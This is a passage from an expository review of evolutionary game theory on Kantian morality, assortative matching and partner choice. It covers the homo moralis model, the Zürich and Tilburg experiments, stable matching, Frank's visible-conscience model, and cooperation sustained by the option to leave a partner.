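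Letting people randomise closes the loophole, but a moral person who randomises can imagine their partner either copying whatever effort the lottery picks, or using the same lottery and perhaps drawing a different effort. If moral people imagine copied efforts, they behave differently from altruists and earn less once β passes 2.72. If they imagine copied lotteries, no newcomer can outearn them, but Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium among such people is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ. The same holds for pairs that divide roles. A moral person who imagines their partner copying a whole plan ("work hard if chosen, rest if not") no longer wastes effort and plays as an altruist would.

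The proof about lotteries shows why evolution favors people who imagine their lottery being copied. When two newcomers of the same type meet, each draws separately, so their average payoff depends on all the combinations of draws. A preference based only on matching draws leaves out the combinations in which the draws differ.

This doesn't change the earlier results for the prisoner's dilemma, because a strategy there is a probability of cooperating, so a moral person already imagines their partner using the same lottery. But it weakens the claim that sorting selects morality rather than altruism. Once moral people imagine the right thing, σ selects behaviour that altruists could also produce. Morality's main remaining advantage is that moral people avoid some bad equilibria, such as the old option in the coordination game. This matters because a population of altruists stuck at such an equilibrium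 is open to invasion.

In Alger and Weibull's later model with Lehmann, stable preferences can include altruism or spite alongside self-interest and morality. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) explain in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* that altruism or spite appears when people's preferences are about material payoffs such as money or food. If people care directly about reproductive success, the model favours only self-interest and morality, as Alger and Weibull's 2013 model does.

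### Do humans fit the conditions?

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen also asked whether the theory predicts morality in the right species. If morality comes from sorting combined with hidden preferences, it should appear first in a species with a lot of both. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* finds the evidence "mixed at best".

Human groups are not much more genetically distinct from one another than groups of other primates are. Humans are good at recognising kin, which makes it easier to treat relatives differently. Male chimpanzees, by contrast, favour their maternal brothers but apparently fail to recognise their paternal ones. But people also behave morally towards non-relatives. Humans are exceptionally good at working out what others want, especially relatives and people they deal with regularly, so the assumption that preferences are hidden fits humans worse than it fits other animals.

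The point about unrelated people is weaker than it looks, because σ can be positive among them in Alger and Weibull's model, as in the business-school example. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* also cites a finding that human groups differ more in culture than in genes. The point about hidden preferences is harder to answer, because the theorem no longer applies when preferences are visible. In 2012, Alger and Weibull studied sorting with visible preferences and found that altruism can evolve, with more of it when efforts are complements and less when they are substitutes. But they considered only different degrees of altruism and spite, so that model does not show whether altruists would beat moral people.

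Sorting helps cooperators only if people are more strongly sorted when they cooperate than when they compete, as *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* also notes. The model developed with Lehmann already allows for this.

### One game, six utility functions

People's choices can show whether they have moral motives, whatever evolution favours in theory. Testing for these motives is difficult because someone who cooperates may be moral, altruistic or optimistic about their partner. Experimenters therefore ask participants what they expect others to do, and use games in which moral and altruistic motives lead to different choices.

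In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, including Weibull (2020), studied 96 students in Zürich using a single game. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30, and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 5. Before roles were assigned at random, each student chose a first move and a response to each possible first move, and estimated how likely others were to cooperate in response.

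As second movers, 45 students always defected, 36 copied the first mover, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first mover. Simple altruism cannot explain the 36 who copied. An altruist rewards cooperation only if 30 + 30α is at least 50 + 5α, which requires α to be at least 4/5, and punishes defection only if 10 + 10α is at least 5 + 50α, which requires α to be at most 1/8. A moral person can do both if κ is at least 4/5 and they also cooperate when moving first, as 33 of the 36 did. If both players followed this plan, each would earn 30 in either role, and the threat to punish defection would not reduce their earnings because nobody would defect.

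Miettinen and colleagues compared six utility functions: self-interest, altruism, *homo moralis*, inequity aversion (a dislike of earning more or less than the partner), conditional welfare (a concern for the partner that depends on who earns more) and reciprocity (conditional welfare with less concern for a partner who has defected).

| Utility function | Free parameters | Share of students whose choices it fits | Fit minus permissiveness | BIC (lower is better) |
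|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |

The 83% for *homo moralis* overstates how well it fits. To get the shares in the third column, the researchers divided the students into eight groups according to their choices and picked the best parameter for each group. *Homo moralis* was also the most permissive of the six functions, able to accommodate 55% of the possible combinations of choices and beliefs. It still comes first in the fourth column, which corrects for permissiveness and uses four groups instead of eight. But on the BIC, a statistical score that penalises extra parameters, it falls behind all three functions that involve comparing payoffs. When the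 researchers treated all the students as one type, the best-fitting values of κ and the weight on altruism were both zero. About 85% of the students defected after a defection, and any general concern for the partner makes that choice less likely.

Altruism does poorly on every measure. The evidence for morality depends on the scoring method, and it comes from one game with three choices per student.

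### Eighteen games

Van Leeuwen and Alger collected much more data on each person. At Tilburg University, 136 participants played 18 games for money: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. They made choices in both roles and reported their beliefs about others at every decision point.

A trust game shows how such data can reveal moral reasoning. The first player can refuse to invest, which leaves both with 30. If they invest, the second player either shares, so that both get R, or keeps most of the money, so that the investor gets 10 and the keeper gets 90. If someone would share in the second role but is sure that their partner will keep, raising R from 50 to 70 should not affect whether they invest if they care only about actual outcomes, because they don't expect to receive R. It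 can affect a moral person's choice. For a moral person with κ = 1/4 and no particular dislike of being behind, investing means a certain loss of 20, which counts as 15 after they weight it by 3/4. If everyone acted as they do, they would gain R − 30 in each of the two roles, and they weight this total gain by 1/4. At R = 50 the weighted gain is ¼ × 40 = 10, which is less than 15, so they refuse to invest. At R = 70 it is ¼ × 80 = 20, so they invest.

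The researchers estimated each person's dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, and κ. Their main results cover 112 participants and exclude 24 whose estimates were implausibly large. The median κ was 0.10. A model that treated everyone as one type also gave a κ of 0.10, along with a dislike of being behind and of being ahead. A model with two types fit much better. In that model, about 62% of participants disliked both being behind and being ahead, about 38% disliked only being behind, and both types had a κ of 0.10. Assuming that people are risk-averse raises the estimates of κ to between 0.17 and 0.24, but about 41% of participants then appear to enjoy being ahead.

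These values are far below the 4/5 that reciprocating students in Zürich would need. *Homo moralis* had to explain all cooperation in Zürich, whereas in Tilburg the dislike of inequality could explain much of it, leaving less for morality to explain.

The group estimates of κ are consistently positive, but morality is hard to detect in individuals and adds little to predictions of their choices. The researchers used the BIC to find the simplest adequate description of each person. Only 21 of the 112 descriptions included a moral term, while 77 included a dislike of being ahead. Another 21 people were best described as purely selfish. The researchers also predicted each person's choices in one game from their choices in the other 17. Self-interest alone predicted 48.8% of choices correctly. Adding morality to the dislike of inequality raised the share of correct predictions from 55.2% to 55.5%,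 while adding reciprocity instead raised it to 59.1%. Morality improved predictions more when the researchers assumed risk aversion and grouped participants into one or two types.

In later research that reuses the Tilburg data, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) show that, under preferences combining social and moral concerns, only people with some spite reject positive offers in the ultimatum game. A stronger moral concern amplifies the spite, making these people reject even larger offers.

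Participants in both experiments were told that they might end up in either role, which may encourage people to ask what would happen if others did the same. *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines this possibility with an experiment in which participants decide whether to sell a "lemon", a bad product, to a willing buyer. The experiment varies how salient it is that the roles could have been reversed. If the possibility of role reversal does prompt moral concerns, estimates from Zürich and Tilburg may overstate how moral people are when they know their role from the start.

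### From κ to σ

The theory predicts that κ equals σ, but neither the Zürich nor the Tilburg experiment measured σ. Participants met anonymous partners at random, so there was no sorting in the laboratory, and any moral concern they showed came from outside it. If the theory is right, a κ of 0.10 means that σ was about 0.10 in the interactions that shaped their preferences. That value is plausible, but so are many others. A κ of 0.10 would also have modest effects. In the running prisoner's dilemma, people with this κ and no other concern for their partners always defect, and in the public-good example they contribute about 2.13 instead of 2.

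A positive κ could also have other origins. Parents and schools may teach people to ask "what if everyone did that?" for reasons unrelated to sorting, and moral people may have prospered because others preferred them as partners. The finding that Tilburg participants combined morality with altruism or spite does not strongly favour the later model with Lehmann, because that model allows concern for others to be positive or negative.

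The differences between participants raise a separate difficulty, because the 2013 theorem describes a population in which one type, or several that behave alike, has displaced the others. In Tilburg, the larger of the two main groups often cooperated if their partner did, while the smaller group mostly defected regardless.

A sharper test would check whether κ varies with σ. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest comparing populations with different histories of migration and conflict between groups, which should have led to different preferences. Within one population, researchers could check whether people have a higher κ towards classmates than towards strangers, after controlling for how they expect each to behave.

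## Everyone wants the same good partners

The moral people in Alger and Weibull's model take whatever partner the matching process gives them. Suppose instead that people can choose, and that they all rank partners the same way, without caring whether a partner is similar to them. They still end up with similar partners, because the highest-ranked people accept only one another and everyone else has to choose from those who remain. This explanation doesn't assume a preference for similarity, which would itself have to be explained.

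### Three singers and three pianists

Three singers and three pianists want to form duos. Every singer thinks Ada is the best pianist, followed by Ben and then Cleo. Every pianist thinks Xenia is the best singer, followed by Yusuf and then Zoe. There are six ways to form three duos, but only one is a stable matching. Xenia and Ada are each other's first choice, so they would leave any arrangement that separated them. Once they are together, Yusuf and Ben are each other's best remaining choice, which leaves Zoe with Cleo.

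In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced stable matchings and described a procedure for finding one. Each singer asks their favourite pianist. All three ask Ada, who holds on to Xenia's offer and turns down the others. Yusuf and Zoe then ask Ben, who holds on to Yusuf's offer and turns down Zoe, who then asks Cleo and is accepted. Gale and Shapley proved that this procedure produces a stable matching whatever the rankings are. There may be several stable matchings when people disagree about who is best, and the side that asks gets the one it likes most. If everyone agrees, there is only one, so it makes no difference which side asks.

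Zoe did not want the weakest pianist, and she asked two others first. If she had wanted a partner of her own standard, she would have asked Cleo straight away. Offers and refusals can therefore show what people want when the final pairs cannot, so researchers study messages on dating sites.

The argument also works within a single population. The two best people pair up, then the next two, and so on.

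This explanation covers only traits that people rank alike. It cannot explain why Catholics marry Catholics and Protestants marry Protestants, unless religion is correlated with something that both groups value. And if people judge partners on several qualities, spouses will be similar in overall appeal but may differ in each quality, as when someone rich and plain marries someone poor and beautiful.

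### When partners can pay each other

Zoe might win Ada over by offering her a larger share of the duo's fees. Gary Becker's *A Theory of Marriage* (1973) studies this possibility by letting partners divide what they produce however they like. Agreement about who is best is then not enough to bring similar people together, because matches also depend on who would pay most for the best partner.

Suppose the musicians have skills of 3, 2 and 1, and a duo earns the product of its members' skills. Xenia's duo would earn 9 with Ada and 3 with Cleo, so she gains 6 by having Ada. Zoe's duo would earn 3 with Ada and 1 with Cleo, a gain of only 2. Xenia can therefore outbid Zoe for Ada, and the best musicians play together. If a duo's earnings instead equal the skill of its better member, Xenia's duo earns 3 with either pianist, while Zoe's still gains 2 by having Ada. Zoe can then outbid Xenia for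 Ada, and the two best musicians end up in different duos.

In Becker's model, like pairs with like when the partners' traits are complementary, meaning that a better partner adds more to what the pair produces when the other partner is also good. With two types, a pair of the better type and a pair of the worse type must together produce more than two mixed pairs.

The running prisoner's dilemma example fails this test. A pair of cooperators earns 10 and a pair of defectors earns 6, for a total of 16, while two mixed pairs earn 9 each, for a total of 18. A defector gains 4 from having a cooperator as a partner instead of another defector, while a cooperator gains only 3. If payments are possible, a defector can therefore afford to pay a cooperator to be its partner. For example, a defector who earns 7 and pays 3.5 of it keeps 3.5, and the cooperator ends up with 5.5. Both do better than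 they would with their own type, where the defector would earn 3 and the cooperator 5.

If partners could pay each other freely, this game would thus produce mixed pairs, but the payments would not hurt cooperators. If cooperators are scarce, defectors compete for them until each defector keeps only 3 and each cooperator earns 6. If defectors are scarce, cooperators compete for them until each cooperator earns 5 and each defector earns 4. Cooperators earn more than defectors in both cases because defectors pay them for cooperating.

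Often partners cannot pay each other freely. A friend may refuse money, and a business partner who plans to cheat may also fail to pay. In *Beauty Is a Beast, Frog Is a Prince* (2007), Patrick Legros and Andrew Newman showed that in such cases like pairs with like if a high type can always outbid a low type for a high partner, given what each would give up to make the offer. If partners can pay each other freely, this is Becker's condition. If they cannot pay at all, a shared ranking is enough, as with the singers. If they can pay only to a limited extent, the outcome depends on how easily each type can transfer benefits to a partner.

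In the running game, suppose some of each payment is lost on the way. A cooperator must receive more than 3 to prefer a defector to another cooperator, and a defector will pay for a cooperator only if the payment is less than 4. The two can therefore agree only if more than three-quarters of the payment arrives. If a quarter or more is lost, players pair with their own type.

### A conscience that others can see

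Cooperators must be able to recognize one another in order to accept only other cooperators as partners. The economist Robert Frank based his explanation of why people have a conscience on this requirement.

He started from a problem that Thomas Schelling had illustrated with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper wants to free his victim, and the victim promises not to go to the police, but both know the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the victim talked.

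A conscience can also make a promise believable, if other people can tell that the person has one. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that although a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when trust is needed. People who would feel too guilty to cheat get offers that others do not.

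In Frank's model, honest people never cheat a partner, while dishonest people always do. Two people can either enter a joint venture, which is a prisoner's dilemma, or make a limited deal that requires no trust and gives each of them the same payoff as mutual defection, which is 3 in the running example. If p is the chance that a partner is honest, an honest person's expected payoff from the venture is 5p + 2(1 − p), so they enter it only if p is at least 1/3.

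A person's voice, face and posture give off a signal of honesty. The signal is higher on average for honest people, but some dishonest people have high signals too. Everyone, honest or not, wants a partner with a high signal. The two people with the highest signals pair up first, then the next two, and so on, so partners have nearly equal signals.

In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's article, 鵜野 (2021) works through the model with bell-shaped distributions of signals. Honest people have signals between 1 and 5, and dishonest people between 0 and 4. About 14% of honest people therefore have a signal higher than any dishonest person's.

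When honest people are very rare, almost anyone with a signal below 4 is dishonest. Only the 14% of honest people with unmistakable signals enter ventures, and they choose one another as partners. With the payoffs from the running example, they earn 5 while everyone else earns 3. Honest people then average 3.28, slightly more than dishonest people, so the number of honest people grows.

When nearly everyone is honest, people trust any partner whose signal doesn't clearly mark them as dishonest. About 86% of dishonest people are trusted and earn 7 from an honest partner, while the rest earn 3. Dishonest people therefore average 6.43, compared with 5 for honest people, so dishonesty spreads. Because each type does better when it is rare, the population settles at a mixture of both.

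Neither type wants its own kind in this model. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* points out that the sorting is produced by the information people have about one another, which Frank takes as given.

### What it costs to find out

Frank also considered what happens when reading people's signals takes time and effort. For a simpler version in the running game, suppose that a cooperator can either give up 1 unit of payoff to identify another cooperator for certain or take a partner at random. Let h be the share of cooperators in the population.

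A cooperator who screens earns 5 − 1 = 4. One who takes a chance earns 5h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 3h on average. Screening is better when 2 + 3h is less than 4, that is, when h is below 2/3.

| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Screen | 4 | 3 |
| 1/2 | Screen | 4 | 3 |
| 3/4 | Take a random partner | 4.25 | 6 |
| 9/10 | Take a random partner | 4.7 | 6.6 |

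When cooperators make up less than 2/3 of the population, they pair off and leave the defectors to pair with each other, so cooperators become more common. Above 2/3, cooperators stop checking, and defectors gain. The population therefore settles at 2/3 cooperators.

When screening takes less from a cooperator's payoff, fewer defectors remain. If it takes c, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/3, which is 90% when c is 0.3 and 50% when c is 1.5. If c is 2 or more, a cooperator who screens earns no more than a defector does from another defector, so cooperators cannot begin to spread. In 鵜野's version, which keeps the imperfect signals, uses payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sets c at 0.25, the share of honest players settles between 48% and 62.5%.

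The result of 2/3 assumes that cooperators all stop screening together. If the others keep screening and pair off with each other, a cooperator who stops will find only defectors left and earn 2. Cooperators could then keep screening above 2/3, until hardly any defectors remained.

This example is also a problem for theories in which preferences adapt to a given σ. σ is 1 when cooperators are the rare newcomers, because they screen, and 0 when defectors are, because nobody screens. Since people choose their partners, the degree of sorting depends on who is already in the population, so there is no single σ for preferences to adapt to.

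### Labels that are sometimes wrong

In Frank's model, some honest people have signals that no cheat can match. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001) discusses voluntary matching when the signs of a person's type are informative but imperfect. Suppose everyone carries a visible label, "cooperator" or "defector", which is right more often than not. Everyone would rather play with someone labelled a cooperator, so people with that label pair with one another, leaving those labelled defectors to pair among themselves.

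The table shows what happens in the running game if both kinds of label are right 90% of the time.

| Share of cooperators | Share of "cooperator" labels that are right | σ | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 2.23 | 3.04 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.39 | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.64 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.39 | 4.82 | 5.20 |

In the first row, a population of 10,000 contains 100 cooperators, 90 of them correctly labelled. But 990 of the 9,900 defectors are also labelled cooperators, so a cooperator who insists on a partner with that label still usually gets a defector. In the last row, the labels add little because almost everyone cooperates, and even half of the people labelled defectors are cooperators.

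Cooperators die out if they start at less than about 8% of the population. If they start above that level, their share moves to about 85% and stays there. Choice can sustain a largely cooperative population but cannot create one from a few cooperators. Something else, such as kinship or a chance cluster, would have to bring them past 8%. Alger and Weibull measure their index where newcomers are rare, so it would be zero here, even though σ reaches 0.64 when the types are equally common.

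In this game, cooperators can survive only if the labels are right at least about 82.5% of the time. If the labels are right 80% of the time, cooperators earn less than defectors whatever the mix of the two in the population, and they disappear.

This helps to interpret an experimental objection to Frank. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher report that people predicted others' choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. But selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players. The title refers to a thought experiment in biology in which altruists recognise each other by their green beards.

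Frank (2005) answered them in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*. He had earlier proposed that economists may add other tastes to self-interest only if they can plausibly show that these tastes do not hold people back in competition for resources. Conditional cooperators who earn less than selfish players seem to fail that test. To pass it, cooperators need to predict well, not just better than chance, and be able to turn down partners they distrust.

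### Mimicry

If looking honest attracts good partners, dishonest people will try to look honest too. The monarch butterfly stores poison and has a wing pattern that predators learn to avoid. According to 鵜野, the viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern without the effort of storing poison. Both species survive because the copy is imperfect and examining each butterfly closely would take predators too much effort. Cheats may survive among honest people for the same reason.

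Frank argues that mimicry is difficult because people only partly control how their emotions show. Anyone can claim to have a conscience, so the claim is weak evidence of one. The right expression and tone of voice are harder to fake. But even experts make mistakes in detecting lies, so these signs cannot rule out deception.

Selection could improve both the ability to read others and the ability to fool them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes how this arms race might end in a standoff or favour one side. Frank argued that people will put more effort into scrutiny when they have more to lose from cheats. By the same reasoning, cheats will put more effort into deception when they have more to gain. In the running game, a cooperator loses 3 by ending up with a defector instead of another cooperator, and a defector gains 4 by winning a cooperator's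 trust. The incentive to deceive is therefore larger than the incentive to detect deception, although the outcome also depends on how hard each is to do.

Selfish people can also choose to cooperate. Meritocratic matching places people in groups according to their record of cooperation. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* describes how this protects cooperators and gives defectors a reason to reform, since they can then enter more profitable groups. It also finds that imperfect information threatens the system's success. Where such a system works, partners may behave alike without having similar preferences, since some cooperate because they want to and others do so to get better partners.

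### Whom would a moral person choose?

The utility function of *homo moralis* also implies whom such a person would choose as a partner. In the running game, let x and y again be the probabilities that the person and the partner cooperate. If y rises, the moral person's utility rises at the rate

(1 − κ)(4 − x)

This is positive whenever κ is below 1, so such a person prefers a more cooperative partner. The preference weakens as κ increases, because the moral part of the utility function does not depend on what the partner does.

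| Degree of morality κ | Best attainable utility with a certain cooperator | Best attainable utility with a certain defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 5.125 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

More moral people cooperate at least as much as less moral people, whatever the partner does. If degrees of morality were visible, everyone with κ below 1 would therefore want the most moral partners possible. This vertical preference would sort people by κ in a market without payments.

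Full Kantians (κ = 1) would not compete for good partners, because they are as content with a defector as with another Kantian. In a population of Kantians and defectors, every possible set of pairs is therefore stable, since no Kantian would strictly prefer to switch. Yet a Kantian's material payoff is 5 with another Kantian and only 2 with a defector. Selection favours full Kantians when σ is 1, but their own choices would not produce that σ, so something else would have to keep defectors away from them. Full altruists (α = 1) would protect themselves slightly better. They value mutual cooperation at 10 and being exploited at 9, so they would choose a cooperator if they could.

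Moral people are not always the most attractive partners, either. Alger and Weibull give an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. Two people each choose A or B. If they make the same choice, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses A, so the citizens earn nothing from one another.

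| Visitor | Visitor's choice | Citizen earns | Visitor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | B | 2 | 1 |
| Full altruist | B | 2 | 1 |
| Full Kantian | A or B with equal probability | 1 | 0.5 |

The Kantian chooses at random because two people who did so would average 0.75 each, while two who both always chose A, or both always chose B, would get nothing. The citizens would rather meet the selfish visitor, who plays the best response to A and happens to give them the most they can get.

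The difficulty is that partners in this game do better by doing different things. Alger and Weibull note that a benevolent visitor could propose drawing lots for the two roles. Kantians could then follow a rule such as "choose A in the first role and B in the second", and two of them would average 1.5 each. Without a way to assign roles, people may not want a moral partner. Whether they share a preference for moral partners therefore depends on the game, and people who play many different games may not agree on who the good partners are.

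### When the market changes the preferences

How people find partners can also influence which preferences they pass on. Wu and Zhang (2021), in *Preference evolution in different matching markets*, compared random and assortative marriage markets. They assume that people want a partner who suits their own type, so their model has no shared ranking of partners, but people still compete for scarce partners, and this competition is the deciding factor in which preferences are passed on.

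In the simplest version, each man inherits a preference for a wife who works if his mother worked, and for one who stays at home if she didn't. Before marrying, each woman decides whether to work based on how burdensome work would be for her and what sort of husband she can expect, since she is happier with a man who approves of her choice.

If couples form at random, women do best to choose what most men want. The more women work in one generation, the more men want working wives in the next, and the more women then choose to work. This can lead to two stable outcomes. In one of Wu and Zhang's illustrations, the share of women who work falls to almost zero over the generations if fewer than about 31% of men want a working wife, and rises to nearly 100% if more do.

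In an assortative market, working women marry men who want working wives, as long as there are enough of them. A working woman can therefore find a suitable husband even if most men would disapprove, provided few other women are competing for the same men. This reduces the penalty for an unusual choice, and the population cannot get stuck at either extreme. With the same numbers, about 84% of women end up working, whatever the starting point.

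Wu and Zhang also combined the two markets, letting some people marry at random and the rest assortatively. The combined market has one stable outcome until the share of random marriages passes a critical level, and two beyond it. A large temporary shock, such as a war that brings many women into work, can therefore change attitudes permanently if couples form mostly at random. If the market is mostly assortative, attitudes return to where they were.

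## People leave bad partners

Frank's honest people have to recognise one another before they play. People can also learn what a partner is like by playing, and leave if they dislike the result. Researchers call this conditional dissociation, or the option to leave. It can group cooperators together even if nobody can see any trait beforehand and new partners meet at random, because pairs of cooperators stay together while other pairs break up.

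### How lasting pairs sort a population

Suppose that 500 cooperators and 500 defectors repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the running example. Everyone without a partner draws one at random from the other singles, and nobody knows how a new partner behaved in the past. A cooperator who meets a defector leaves after one round. Two defectors also part, since each hopes to find a cooperator. Two cooperators want to stay together, but outside events, such as a move to another town, separate one in ten of these pairs after each round.

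In the first round the pairs are random, and defectors earn 5 on average while cooperators earn 3.5. But 250 cooperators are paired with each other, and 225 of them stay together. The other 275 cooperators return to the pool of singles with all 500 defectors, so only 35% of singles now cooperate. Defectors still earn more in the second and third rounds, but cooperators earn more from the fourth round onwards.

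The numbers eventually settle. Let y be the number of cooperators who are single at the start of a round. A fraction y/(y + 500) of them draw another cooperator, and the resulting pairs last 10 rounds on average, so 10y²/(y + 500) cooperators are in cooperative pairs at any time. Nine-tenths of these keep their partner for the next round, and the remaining cooperators are single:

y = 500 − 9y²/(y + 500)

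This simplifies to 10y² = 250,000, so y is about 158.

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Single at the start of a round | 158 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Chance that the partner cooperates | 76% | 24% |
| Average payoff per round | 4.28 | 3.96 |

The difference between the two chances, σ, is about 0.52. All the sorting comes from the 342 cooperators who kept their partner from the round before. A single person of either type has the same 24% chance of drawing a cooperator, so σ is zero among new pairs.

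### How long relationships must last

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, asked whether the option to leave can sustain cooperation without reputation, retaliation or kinship. In their model, each player either always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for whether to stay after a partner cooperates and whether to stay after a partner defects. This makes eight possible strategies. Players die at random, and the newcomers who replace them tend to copy whoever earns most.

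Their answer is that leaving is enough if people live long enough. For the running game, their formulas give the following results.

| Average length of a cooperative pair | Share of cooperators needed to start | Stable share of cooperators | Cooperators among singles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 rounds | None is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 rounds | 33% | 43% | 25% | 4.00 |
| 10 rounds | 11% | 76% | 40% | 4.61 |
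| 20 rounds | 4% | 89% | 46% | 4.83 |
| 100 rounds | 0.8% | 98% | 49% | 4.97 |

The last three columns describe the stable mixture. Defectors never disappear from it, because a defector who can exploit a population of cooperators earns 7 every round. Even when 98% of people cooperate, half of those looking for a partner are defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues compare this to Gresham's law, by which worn banknotes circulate while people keep the crisp ones.

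Universal defection is stable too, however long people live, because a lone cooperator never finds anyone worth staying with. Whether a population escapes it depends on how often newcomers pick a strategy at random. Simulations tested this with 400 players and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When one newcomer in twenty chose at random, cooperation collapsed if people lived for fewer than about 9 rounds and prevailed from any starting point if they lived for more than about 38. Between these values, the population could settle in either state and sometimes switched. When only one newcomer in a hundred chose at random, people had to live for 182 rounds to guarantee cooperation.

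Defectors can even help bring about cooperation. One simulation began with naive cooperators who never left a partner. Defectors exploited them and multiplied until few naive cooperators remained. The defectors then mostly met one another, and another type of cooperator, which left defectors, took over.

### Cheats who leave first

The option to leave also helps cheats, because they can go before their partner retaliates. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the examples of a worker who shirks and finds a new employer, and a borrower who defaults and moves to another city. In their model, strategies can depend on everything that has happened within the current partnership. They show that a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round cannot last, because a player who defects, leaves and repeats this with the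 next partner would earn the highest payoff in every round.

One defence against cheats is to start slowly. Partners defect for a fixed number of rounds without splitting up, and then each cooperates for as long as the other does. A cheat who leaves has to repeat the unproductive opening with someone new. In the running game, if pairs last 20 rounds on average unless someone walks out, one opening round is not quite enough to deter cheats. Two rounds are enough, and everyone then earns about 4.81 per round.

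A population can do better if some people wait longer than others before cooperating. With the same numbers, a mixture in which about 91% of singles wait one round and 9% wait two is stable, and everyone earns about 4.88. When the two types meet, the one who waits two rounds exploits the other, and the pair breaks up. The risk of such a meeting makes a compatible partner worth keeping, which deters cheating without requiring everyone to wait a long time before cooperating. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that such stable mixtures, where they exist, are more efficient than any stable population in which everyone waits equally long.

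Slow starters also destabilize the simple mixture of cooperators and defectors. When two of them meet, they defect at first but then stay together and cooperate, so they earn more than ordinary defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that when people live long enough and strategies can be of any complexity, every finite mixture is vulnerable to some sequence of newcomers.

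A better test is therefore how much players cooperate over a long period in which strategies come and go. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of 100 players with a very wide range of strategies. Averaged over many combinations of benefits and durations, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave than when they could not. The figure depends on the range of benefits included, but the option to leave did not reduce cooperation at any combination. Cooperation broke down from time to time in both settings, but populations recovered from universal defection sooner when players could leave.

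### When most singles are defectors

Leaving is only worthwhile if there is a reasonable chance of finding someone better. In the running game, a cooperator whose partner defects gets 2 per round. Let s be the share of cooperators among singles, and let k be the cost of finding a new partner. A search has a chance s of leading to a partnership that pays 3 more per round for an average of 10 rounds, so leaving is worthwhile if

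30s > k

When 24% of singles cooperate, as in the worked example, a cooperator should leave unless a search costs more than 7.2, which is more than anyone can earn in a single round. When 1% of singles cooperate, a cost of 0.3 is enough to make the cooperator stay and be exploited.

A penalty for searching helps cooperators as long as they still leave defectors, because defectors have to search more often. In the worked example, defectors look for a partner every round and cooperators about once in three rounds. If each search reduced a player's payoff by 0.5, defectors would lose 0.5 per round and cooperators only 0.16, which would raise the cooperators' lead from 0.32 to 0.66. Izquierdo and colleagues likewise find that delays in finding a partner do not undermine cooperation in their model.

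Instead of leaving, a cooperator could stay and defect in return, for a payoff of 3 per round rather than 2. If search is free, leaving is better than retaliating only when more than 1 in 21 singles (about 4.8%) cooperate. This hardly limits the case for leaving, because cooperators are already dying out when they make up less than 6.9% of singles. Graser and colleagues similarly prove that, for strategies with a slow start, whenever retaliating does better than leaving, both do worse than always defecting.

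Retaliation has one advantage over leaving, which is that it keeps a cheat tied to a partner who no longer cooperates, while leaving frees the cheat to exploit someone else. So when cheats are very rare, they earn more among people who leave than among people who retaliate. When cheats are more common, leaving becomes the harsher punishment, because a cheat whose partner has left mostly finds other cheats among the people looking for a partner.

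### How demanding to be

So far a partner has either cooperated or defected. Real partners put in varying amounts of effort, and people have to decide how much is enough. In *Choosiness for Cooperation*, Yam describes a 2008 model by John McNamara and colleagues in which two traits evolve. Cooperativeness is how much an individual gives up to help a partner, and choosiness determines how readily they leave a partner who does too little. Anyone who leaves or loses a partner gets another at random.

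An individual does best in any one round by letting its partner do most of the work. But among choosy partners, an individual who does this keeps losing them, and each separation reduces its payoff. Over many rounds, these losses exceed what it gains by saving effort, so cooperativeness and choosiness rise together. The two traits depend on each other because leaving a partner is pointless if all the others are equally lazy, and extra effort is wasted on a partner who would have stayed anyway.

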